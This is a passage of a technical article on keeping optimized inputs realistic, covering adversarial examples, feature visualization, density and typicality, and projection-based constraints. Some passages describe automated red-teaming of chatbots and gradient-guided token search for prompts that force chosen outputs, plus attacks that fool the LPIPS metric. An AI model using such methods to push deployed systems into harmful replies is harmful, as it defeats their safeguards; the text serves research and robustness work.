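# Hard constraints versus soft penalties for keeping optimized inputs on-distribution

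## Optimized inputs and why they drift away from real data

An optimized input is an image, a text or another piece of data found by searching for inputs that raise a chosen score of a machine-learning model. Researchers make such inputs to learn what a model mistakes for something else, what one of its internal units responds to, or what wording gets it to produce a harmful answer. An unrestricted search tends to end on an input unlike anything the model will receive in use, so researchers may learn little from it about the model's ordinary behaviour. Several methods try to keep the search on-distribution, meaning among inputs like those in real data. Some use a hard constraint, which forbids unrealistic inputs outright, and others use a soft penalty, which allows them but lowers their score.

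In its bare form the problem has one line:

x* = argmax f(x), over all possible inputs x

Here f is the target score, for example the activation of a unit or the probability of a certain output. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels consists of 154,587 numbers, and x may be any setting of them. Almost all settings look like television static, and the formula has no term that keeps x close to real data.

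### What the search is for

The best-known use of optimized inputs comes from security research. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model handles it wrongly. The target score is usually the classification loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. Researchers measure a model's fragility by the size of the smallest alteration that works, and developers add adversarial examples to the training data to make models more robust.

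Other researchers run the same search to explain a model. In feature visualization, they synthesize an image that activates one unit of a network as strongly as possible, and infer from it what the unit detects. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare this to the work of Hubel and Wiesel, who in the 1950s showed a cat different images until they found what made a cell in its visual cortex fire. Real photographs can also be used, but they are more ambiguous. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause may be the bird or the branch. Counterfactual explanations apply the search to a single decision, changing an input until the model decides differently. Someone whose loan application failed might learn that the model would have approved it at a higher income. The explanation is useful only if the changed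 application could exist, which it could not if it listed an age of nineteen and twenty years of employment.

In language models, the unit under study is often a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to one recognizable pattern. For example, *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) uses a feature that is active on text about magnets.

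Automated red-teaming searches for inputs that make a model misbehave before users or attackers find them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot while a classifier flagged offensive replies. They wanted well-formed questions because nonsense strings would not represent failures that users may encounter. *GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), describes an attacking model that OpenAI used in training a production model, GPT-5.6. Without restrictions, such an attacker can succeed by tampering with things that no realistic adversary controls, so automatic checks reject those attacks.

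### How the search works

For images the standard procedure is gradient ascent. An image classifier is a chain of differentiable operations, so a computer can work out, for all pixels at once, how fast the target score would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates is the gradient. The search starts from some image, shifts every pixel a little in proportion to its rate, recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats:

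xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂f(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The number ε sets the step size. The calculus is the same as in training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The result depends a good deal on the starting image. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a search from random noise often yields unrecognizable patterns, while a search from a real photograph easily yields an adversarial example.

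Text offers no small steps. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies a tenth of the way from "dog" to "grand". The usual way round this goes back to *HotFlip* (2017), a method for attacking text classifiers. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies that vector by a matrix, so the score has a derivative with respect to every entry, zeros included. The estimated effect of swapping an old token for a new one at position i is

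∂f/∂x(i, new) − ∂f/∂x(i, old)

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every token at every position. Testing each swap directly would take about 600,000 runs of the model for a prompt of twelve tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between two tokens, which it seldom does. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used attack on language models, therefore uses it only to shortlist replacement tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) built on that method in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. In each of 300 rounds, they shortlisted the 512 tokens with the most promising gradients for each position, made 32 copies of each prompt with one token swapped for a shortlisted one, ran the model on every copy and kept the best.

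Cardoso and colleagues tested how useful the shortlist is. Swaps that improved the score were spread almost evenly over the gradient ranking, although the few large improvements clustered near the top. Runs from the same starting prompt also ended with different activations, typically differing by a fifth of the highest activation known from real text. If a search over text finds no suitable input, that is weak evidence that none exists.

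### Why free search leaves the data

Suppose that inputs have two coordinates, a and b. In real data, they vary independently around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for a and 0.01 for b. The target score is f = a + b. Both derivatives equal 1, so the gradient points halfway between the axes, and a step of length 1 along it from the centre lands at a = b = 0.707. That is an ordinary value for a, 0.7 standard deviations from the mean, but for b it is 71 standard deviations from the mean, far outside the range of real data.

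The score at that point is 1.41, which is not unusual. If the data follow a normal distribution, about one real point in thirteen scores higher. The search could have reached the same score without moving along axis B, at the ordinary point a = 1.41, b = 0. The gradient includes B because it measures how steeply the score changes per unit of input, which does not depend on how far the data spread in each direction.

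Changing the units changes the path the optimizer takes. If each axis is measured in its own standard deviations, the score becomes u + 0.01v, and a step of length 1 moves almost entirely along A. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert recommend this kind of rescaling for images. They note that it changes the direction of steepest ascent and the speed along each direction, but does not move the optima.

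Real images have many directions along which they vary little. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 86 directions account for 90 percent of the variance in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the number is 98.

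A network could in principle learn to ignore the directions in which data hardly vary. Melamed and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, ordinary training does not bring this about. Each update to a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the vector moves only in directions that the data span. Its component in every other direction keeps its random starting value. For a two-layer network with d inputs and m hidden units, and data confined to a flat subspace that lacks ℓ of the d directions, the part of the gradient pointing out of the subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

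√(kℓ / 2md)

where k is the number of hidden units active on the input. With half the units active and nine-tenths of the directions empty, the bound is about 0.47. Under further assumptions they also construct a small change along the empty directions that flips the network's label. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce the effect. The theorem does not cover deeper networks or curved data, though the experiments suggest that these remedies may carry over to deeper networks.

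Modern image models show something similar. Photographs contain little energy in high spatial frequencies, the fine pixel-to-pixel alternations, so these frequencies correspond fairly well to axis B. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, optimized images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found far more high-frequency energy in them than in photographs. Images optimized for older networks such as VGG did not have this excess, so the architecture must also contribute.

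The common measure for text is perplexity, the exponential of the mean cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 40 means that a language model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Thompson and colleagues measured a typical perplexity of roughly 40 for twelve-token pieces of ordinary text. They then searched for prompts that would make the language model Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next word, without using "dog" in the prompt. They scored each prompt by the margin of "dog" over the most likely other word, and varied how heavily the search penalized unlikely text. The most fluent result, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", had a perplexity of 72 and a score of −1.58, so another word was still more likely than "dog". The highest-scoring prompt, at 4.62, was a jumble of word fragments and brackets with a perplexity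 of 18,840, which is 5.6 standard deviations above the average for ordinary text on a logarithmic scale.

Unconstrained optimized prompts can be informative about a feature even when they are gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters, one of them an author, judge prompts for 60 features. Unconstrained prompts with higher activation tended to show the feature's pattern more clearly (a correlation of 0.645).

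Fluent inputs can still be unrealistic. Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from its original way of writing. With the weakest penalty, more than 40 percent of its questions drew an offensive reply, up from 3.7 percent before this training. But 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A person might well ask any one of these questions, but no population of users would ask them that often.

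### Two early demonstrations

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier answer l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

An exact solution is hard to compute, so they instead minimized c|r| + loss(x + r, l) within the same pixel limits, adjusting c until the altered image received the label l. This early formulation combined a soft penalty on the size of the change with a hard constraint on the range of the pixels.

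The method worked on every image tested. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The direction of a change mattered much more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable but still left accuracy at 51 percent, while optimized changes of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

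The altered digits also fooled a network they were not computed against. Szegedy and colleagues computed changes against a network trained on half of the digits and enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1. A network trained on the other half then misclassified 43 percent of the altered images, compared with 2.7 percent of images with random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such inputs lie in pockets of extremely low probability, so a test set almost never includes one, even though there is one close to nearly every test image. They could not say how often such inputs occur.

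Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement that optimized images stay near a photograph. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps those that a classifier labels with the highest confidence. On handwritten digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that the network classified as a digit with 99.99 percent confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with images mutated pixel by pixel. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was about 22 percent, though 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99 percent. When the algorithm evolved small pattern-drawing programs instead of separate pixels, the median rose to 88 percent in 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognizable images that were classified with 99.99 percent confidence.

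The pattern-drawing programs could have produced recognizable pictures. Visitors to the Picbreeder website had used the same kind of program to breed images that both people and AlexNet recognized, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for similar results. But the score depended only on confidence, and a search isn't guaranteed to end on a realistic image just because the search space contains some.

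Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns boundaries between classes. In a space with so many dimensions, the region on the starfish side of every boundary is vastly larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy, so confidence can be high deep inside the larger region, far from any photograph. The images still had some features of their classes. The one for "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, which suggests that the classifier relied on those colours.

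Retraining the ImageNet classifier with the fooling images as an extra class reduced its median confidence in newly evolved images from 88 to 12 percent. For the digit classifier, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference.

### Three ways to restrain the search

- Projection moves each candidate to the nearest point of an allowed set after every step; for text, rejection discards the candidates that break the rule.
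- Reparameterization searches over the latent code of a generator, that is, over the vector of numbers from which a data-producing model makes one item.
- A soft penalty subtracts from the target score an amount that grows as the input becomes less realistic.

Adding a constraint or penalty changes which inputs the search returns, and therefore what the result is evidence for. A search without either shows real behaviour of the model, but on inputs that may never occur. Using a generator makes the images look natural, but Fel and colleagues object that the contribution of the model under study then can't be separated from the generator's. To draw a conclusion about a model in use, a researcher has to judge both how realistic the input is and how much of what it shows came from the method that made it realistic.

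## What it means for an input to be on-distribution

Researchers use "on-distribution" in at least seven senses. It can mean that an input is valid, lies on the data manifold, has high density, lies in the typical set, is plausible for its class, looks natural to people, or is likely in deployment. The differences matter little for real data, since an ordinary photograph usually meets all seven definitions. They matter for optimized inputs because a search constrained to meet one definition can end on an input that fails the others.

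### Validity and the data manifold

An input is valid if it obeys the rules of its format and, where it describes something physical, the laws of physics. A pixel value in an ordinary image file must be a whole number from 0 to 255, and a nineteen-year-old loan applicant can't have worked for twenty years. A program can check such rules exactly. They exclude many possible loan applications but almost no images, since even television static is a valid image.

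Pictures of one face differ in pose, lighting and expression, which take far fewer numbers to describe than each picture has pixels. Researchers therefore often assume that real images lie on or near a thin, curved region of the input space, called the data manifold. Nobody can define this region mathematically for photographs, so in practice researchers use a generator or a collection of real images in its place.

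Faint noise makes it hard to say whether a photograph is on-distribution. Under a strict definition, the noise moves the photograph off the manifold, but every camera adds some. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere, so the on-distribution region has no sharp edge. The region's thickness may also vary. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate the probability of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. Some photographs could vary in every direction, while others were confined to fewer directions even for changes smaller than one brightness step. A single tolerance for distance from the manifold would therefore be too strict for some photographs and too loose for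 others.

### Why high density misleads

The density at a point is the probability per unit of volume around it. High density does not guarantee that an input is realistic, because in a high-dimensional space the densest point can be unlike any sample.

A list of 1,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is a point in 1,000-dimensional space. The probability density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, nearly all of them between 29 and 34. The density there is about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷, times lower than at the origin. Samples still fall there because the volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r⁹⁹⁹. If the numbers were pixel values,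 with 0 for mid-grey, samples would look like static, and the image with the highest density would be a uniform grey square.

Learned models of images show a similar effect. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed the likelihood of photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The house numbers were likelier than new CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging 2.389 bits per dimension against 3.464, where lower means likelier. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, but a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

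In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, towards high density. They got blank images, cartoons or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and images with higher likelihood compressed to smaller PNG files, with a correlation of 97 percent. The 1,344 images used for this correlation covered seven strengths of blur, so some of it comes from the blur itself. Still, a search that rewards density will tend to remove detail.

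A repeating loop of text is the counterpart of a blank image. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that when a phrase repeats, the language model GPT-2 gives it a higher probability each time. A procedure that looked for the most probable continuation of a story about unicorns repeated the name of a Mexican university. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small language models that transcribe documents, describes the same feedback in newer systems.

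Better density models would not solve this. Le Lan and Dinh prove that even a perfect one ranks inputs in an order that depends on the coordinates used to describe them. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, gives a small example. Suppose x has the density exp(−x) for positive x. Then values near 0 are the densest, and x = 5 is about 150 times less dense. Now describe the same quantity by y = exp(−x). No information is lost, but y is uniform between 0 and 1, so all values are equally dense. In general, an invertible change of coordinates f changes the density according to

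p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where the determinant of the Jacobian matrix J measures how much f stretches the space around x. By choosing the stretching, Le Lan and Dinh can give the points almost any densities they like, and so any ranking. They can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

If a soft penalty is the negative log density, a nonlinear change in how the pixels encode brightness can change which input is best, even though every picture and its target score stay the same. Text has probabilities instead of densities, so the formula does not apply, but Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of tokens has a similarly arbitrary influence.

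### The typical set

The typical set replaces "as probable as possible" with "about as probable as real data usually are". For a sequence of N independent draws from P, it contains every sequence x that satisfies

| −(1/N) log P(x) − H | < δ

where H is the entropy of one draw, meaning the average of −log P, and δ is a tolerance. As N grows, the probability that a random sequence falls in this set approaches 1. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the typical set is a shell at a distance of about 31.6, and it leaves out the origin.

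The typical set also contains many unrealistic points. The point whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 lies exactly √1000 from the origin, so it is typical, but as an image it is another blank square, only brighter. Theis observes that searching for typicality in this setting would only adjust an image's contrast. The test fails completely for a fair coin. Every sequence of N tosses has the same probability, 2⁻ᴺ, so the typical set contains all of them, including the sequence of all heads.

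Typicality is doubtful even as a necessary condition for realism in single photographs, though Theis allows that it may be one. Guth and colleagues estimated the log probabilities of real images and found a broad range, with densely textured images at the low end and sparse ones at the high end. A narrow band around the average would therefore reject many real photographs, and widening it to keep them would make it exclude much less.

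### Class, appearance and use

Some definitions depend on what the input is for. An optimized image offered as a picture of a starfish has to be plausible as a starfish. A photograph of a dog is valid, natural and common, but it doesn't meet this requirement. An adversarial example likewise has to remain plausible for its original class. If someone alters a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8, the classifier is correct to answer 8.

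*Crafting Synthetic Realities* (2024), a study of photorealistic AI-generated images, divides looking natural to people into two parts. An image has factual realism if it seems free of distortion and artificial construction, and psychological realism if what it shows could exist. A flawless picture of a horse grazing on the moon has factual realism but not psychological realism. People also overlook differences that affect a model. The altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues looked normal, yet a test set would almost never include one. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* that no one could tell by sight whether a collection of images came from the full range of natural images or from a very large fixed selection of them.

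The last definition depends on how often a model will receive such an input in use. The red-teaming questions about being invisible that Perez and colleagues collected are hard to classify this way because each question is plausible, but their share of the collection is not. Conversely, sideways, badly lit phone pictures may be rare in a tidy training set but common among users' uploads. Distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to how often an input will appear in deployment unless the training and deployment inputs are alike.

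### What the common measures miss

Perplexity tracks the probability of a text, so, as with density, a repetitive loop can score better than good prose. Holtzman and colleagues therefore recommend generating text whose perplexity is close to that of human text, rather than as low as possible. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide one very unlikely token. If eleven tokens of a prompt each have a probability of 1 in 20 and the twelfth has a probability of 1 in 50,000, the perplexity is about 38, close to the roughly 40 that Thompson and colleagues measured for ordinary text of that length.

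For images, a common measure is the distance to the nearest real example, computed from the two images' internal activations in a trained network. These activations, or features, reflect shapes and textures better than raw pixels do. But differences that the network ignores don't affect the measure, and it gives worse scores to real images with few neighbours. Its results can also differ sharply from those based on likelihood. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022), sketches and artistic renditions received very high likelihoods, although the training data represent them poorly.

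The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, is the standard score for image generators. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a network called Inception and compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of their features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A feature that is always either −1 or +1, with equal chances, has the same mean and standard deviation as a standard normal distribution, so the FID between them is zero even though the two distributions look nothing alike. FID also compares only sets of images, so it can show that a search method tends to produce unrealistic images, but not whether a particular image is realistic.

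Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, compares two individual images. It runs both through a network such as AlexNet and adds up the differences between their features:

d(x, x₀) = Σⱼ (1 / WⱼHⱼ) Σₕ,w ‖ wⱼ ⊙ (oⱼ(x) − oⱼ(x₀)) ‖²

Here oⱼ is the output of layer j at each position (h, w) of its Wⱼ by Hⱼ grid, and the weights wⱼ come from people's judgments of which of two distorted images looks more like an original. Because LPIPS measures distance from an original, it can limit how far an adversarial example strays from a photograph, as in the perceptual attacks of Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. It can't be used this way on an image synthesized from noise, because there is no original to compare it with.

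Human raters can judge an image without an original to compare it with, for example by scoring it from 1 to 5 or guessing whether it is real. Collecting ratings is too slow to do at every step of a search, and the ratings depend on how many images each rater sees. If a generator always returns the same good picture, raters will notice only after seeing several of its outputs.

### Attacks on LPIPS

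A similarity metric that matches human judgments on ordinary images may stop matching them on images altered to fool it. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested the metric LPIPS on 12,227 sets of images, each containing an original and two distorted versions. They used only sets where all human judges had chosen the same version as closer to the original, and LPIPS matched that choice in 92 percent of them. They then altered the closer version to make LPIPS rate the other as closer. Small gradient steps, limited to about 4 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, reversed 78 percent of the correct judgments. Changing a single pixel reversed 82 percent, though the images were only 64 by 64 pixels. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible.

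Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, got a similar result with full photographs. Changing each pixel by at most 0.05 moved nearly every test image more than 0.5 in LPIPS distance from its original. People can supposedly see a difference above that level. They then retrained the LPIPS weights on attacked images, and distances under the new version stayed well below 0.5, even when the attack targeted it.

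Both attacks greatly increase the measured distance between images while hardly changing how they look. A search under an LPIPS limit would exploit the opposite error, where a visible change produces only a small distance, and these experiments do not measure how easily a search could find one. Theis points out more generally that detecting a known set of flaws is much easier than anticipating every unrealistic input an optimizer might reach.

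A second measure offers some protection, although the same image can fool both. Ghildyal and Liu warped 2,726 images to fool LPIPS, then tested them on eighteen other measures. Depending on the measure, the warping reversed between 2 and 31 percent of the judgments that had been correct.

### Realism as randomness

Theis argues that density and typicality both start from the wrong question. They describe x on the assumption that it came from P, when the point is to find out whether it did. That calls for comparing P with other explanations of x. Theis proposes the score

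U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A high score means that x is unrealistic. Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has −log₂ P = 1,000. For an irregular sequence the shortest program is about as long as the sequence itself, so U is near zero. The sequence with nothing but heads needs only a very short program, which leaves U not far below 1,000. Blank images fail for the same reason. Static fails as a photograph because a short program can describe the process that generates it, and that process explains the image far better than photography does.

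Theis calls U a universal critic because it does not depend on which other process may have produced x. Up to a constant, it is at least as sensitive as any computable test that compares P with one specific alternative. U also applies to batches. If nearly all the questions in a batch mention invisibility, describing them together takes less information than describing each one separately, so the batch can score badly even if each question passes.

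No program can compute K in general, so a practical version has to use a compressor. Serrà and colleagues (2020), cited by Theis, found that subtracting the size of the compressed file from −log P nearly removed image models' tendency to assign higher probability to images from other datasets than to images like their training data. *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) gives a related test for binary strings, which rejects a string as non-random if it compresses much better than expected from its proportion of ones.

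A compressor-based score also comes with a guarantee. Hamdi and colleagues define a critic as any function δ for which

Σ P(x) · 2^δ(x) ≤ 1

and −log₂ P(x) minus the compressed length in bits satisfies this condition. It follows that at most one real input in 2ᵐ can score m or higher, so a limit of 10 bits would reject fewer than one real input in a thousand. The guarantee requires the true P. With a learned model in its place, it covers only samples from that model. It also says nothing about how many unrealistic inputs pass, because a compressor finds only certain regularities. An ordinary one would not shorten the binary digits of π, though a brief program can print them.

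Hamdi and colleagues took up Theis's proposal for image compression, replacing the usual demand that all reconstructed images together follow the distribution of the originals with a strict condition on each image. Under the same condition, a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses would need the right proportion of heads and a longest run of about 10 heads, whereas people who invent such sequences make their runs too short. They prove that a compression scheme can meet the condition with essentially no loss of performance. The proof draws candidate reconstructions at random from the source distribution, so they are realistic to begin with. Optimized inputs lack this advantage because the search selects them for a high target score. Theis leaves open whether any practical approximation of the critic could withstand optimization.

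### Which definitions can serve as rules

A hard constraint needs a yes-or-no test for a single input, and the test must remain meaningful when the search optimizes against it. Validity meets this requirement, and researchers should enforce it wherever they can state the rules. For images and text, however, validity alone is far too weak. Plausibility for a class and natural appearance can also serve as hard constraints if people check the inputs after the search and discard those that fail. If an automatic classifier replaces those people, the search can fool that model too.

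Requiring inputs to lie on the data manifold would be a good rule if anyone could test whether they do. Researchers who limit the search to a generator's outputs enforce a different rule, whose quality depends on the generator. Researchers can also limit an input's LPIPS distance from a given photograph, preferably checking the result with another measure that the search did not use.

Density should not be maximized. A minimum density can exclude static but still allows blank images and loops, so density needs an upper limit too. The two limits together form a typicality test, which can reject some bad inputs but is never sufficient for accepting one. Perplexity also needs both limits. A compressor-based critic is a better filter because the share of real inputs its limit rejects is known, at least under the model of P.

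FID and likelihood in deployment can only be scores. FID is computed over a set of inputs. Likelihood in deployment is a matter of degree, and researchers have to estimate it from records of what users send. An input that few users would send may still be worth finding if it causes a serious enough failure.

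## Hard constraints by projection and rejection

A search under a hard constraint looks for the best input within a fixed set C:

maximize f(x) subject to x ∈ C

C contains every input that the researcher is prepared to accept, and no gain in the target score f justifies an exception. For images, the usual method is projected gradient ascent, which repeats two operations:

y = xₜ + ε · ∇f(xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = the point of C nearest to y

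The search runs for a fixed number of steps or stops as soon as the model makes a mistake.

The method is practical only if a computer can find the nearest point quickly. For three common sets there is an exact formula:

- A box limits each coordinate i to the range from lᵢ to uᵢ. The projection replaces yᵢ with min(max(yᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ). A rule such as "change no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels" has this form.
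- A Euclidean ball contains all points within a distance r of a centre c. The projection leaves y alone if it is inside and otherwise returns c + r(y − c)/‖y − c‖.
- A sphere is only the surface of that ball. The projection is c + r(y − c)/‖y − c‖ for points inside as well as outside, except at the centre, where no single point is nearest.

### Errors on a manifold known exactly

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*) uses artificial data to remove any doubt about whether an adversarial example has left the data manifold, which is always open to dispute with photographs. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres centred on the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. The two surfaces are the whole data manifold,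 and a point's distance from the origin gives its true label.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, and they estimated its error rate at below 1 in 10 million. They then ran up to 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on the classification loss, with a step size of 0.01. After every step they rescaled the candidate to its original norm, so it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label.

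The search still found points that the network misclassified. On the inner sphere, the nearest misclassified point was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Searches that ran for all 1,000 steps reached places where the network misclassified an entire circle of the outer sphere.

With a simpler network, Gilmer and colleagues could check for errors without searching. Its output is Σ αᵢzᵢ² − 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input, and it classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, they all did. After training on one million points, 325 did not, although 20 million random test points again revealed no errors. The estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. (These numbers come from the main text; a figure caption has 394 coefficients and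 10⁻¹¹.)

Errors can be this rare and still lie near almost every point because of the geometry of high dimensions. One coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so most of the surface lies close to any given equator. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

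Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 percent and 0.23 for 1 in 10 million. Sixty networks of three designs all came close to the limit. The result need not hold for real images. For MNIST digits, they constructed a set of errors that covers 1 percent of the data but is 6.59 away on average, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent.

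Projection onto the true manifold thus guaranteed that each error was a possible input, with the same density as any other point on its sphere. The errors were still so rare that a randomly drawn point would almost never be one.

### When the allowed set is learned

Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2024), in *On-manifold projected gradient descent*, estimated a manifold from computer-generated pictures of vehicles, rendered at one-degree intervals around and above each vehicle. Their search moved a picture using only the part of the classifier's loss gradient that ran along this manifold. It then returned the picture to the manifold by a smooth interpolation of known pictures, called the Nyström projection. The part of the gradient along the manifold was several orders of magnitude smaller than the whole gradient, so an unrestricted step would have been almost entirely in directions that leave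 the manifold.

One search started from a camera angle of 30 degrees and ended on a misclassified picture at 39 degrees. The error occurred because the classifier had trained only on angles from 10 to 30 degrees, so an input can be on the manifold but outside the training data. Mahler and colleagues observed, but did not prove, that their projection returns roughly the nearest point. They expect that applying the method to real photographs, which seldom vary continuously in a few known angles, will take further work.

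C can also be the range of a generator G, meaning all the images it can produce. Projecting a candidate y then takes an inner search for the latent code z that minimizes ‖G(z) − y‖², and G(z) becomes the next candidate. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using GAN Priors* (2018) uses this method to reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. The outer search still moves through pixel space, which helps it escape local optima that can trap a search over latent codes alone, but the inner search can get trapped too. *Provably Convergent Algorithms for Solving Inverse Problems Using Generative Models* (2021) assumes a routine that finds nearly the nearest point in C, and gradient descent over z worked well in its experiments.

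A diffusion model's denoiser can replace the projection. Given a picture with noise of strength σ, an ideal denoiser returns the average of the clean pictures that could have produced it. In *Denoising as Projection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a gradient step, denoise the result and move part of the way towards the denoised picture, lowering σ as the search proceeds. For convex sets over which the data are spread fairly evenly, they prove that the denoiser's output is within a constant times σ of the true nearest point. On curved manifolds, their guarantee holds only locally and only for reaching a stationary point, where small moves along the manifold no longer help, rather than the best point. In *Landing with the Score*, Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that the nearest point on such a manifold is unique only within a certain distance of it.

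A longer inner search or a lower noise level can reduce the error in finding the nearest point, but neither closes the gap between the learned set and the real manifold. *Projected Gradient Descent Algorithms for Solving Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2022) gives a bound in which one part of the error shrinks with every step. Another part is proportional to the distance between the true image and the nearest one the generator can produce, and it remains however long the search runs. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learned set matches the true one.

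Even if every accepted input lies within a small distance δ of the real manifold, some may still be ordinary adversarial examples, because the change that fools a classifier can be tiny. The search selects for a high target score, so it will favour inputs that the learned set wrongly includes whenever they score higher.

### Rejection for text

For text, finding the nearest valid sentence is rarely practical, so researchers use rejection instead. In each round, the search generates many edited versions of the input, discards those that violate the constraint, and keeps the remaining one with the highest target score. The constraint can be anything a program can check on a single input, such as a ban on certain words, a limit on the number of changes, or a perplexity threshold.

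If only one proposal in 1,000 satisfies the constraint, the search needs an average of 1,000 proposals to find each valid candidate. Rejection can also prevent the search from moving between valid inputs. A search that changes one word at a time can get from "the dog barks" to "the dogs bark" only through "the dogs barks" or "the dog bark", and a grammar rule would reject both. Allowing two changes at once solves this, but for a prompt of twelve tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it raises the number of possible changes from about 600,000 to about 165 billion.

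### Validity rules for tables

Tables of loan applications or network traffic mix numbers with categories, and many of the rules the data must follow are exact. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of rule: fields the attacker cannot change, upper and lower limits, types such as whole numbers or categories, and relations between fields.

Take a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1 percent interest a month. With a monthly interest rate r and a term of t months, the monthly instalment has to be

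instalment = amount · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

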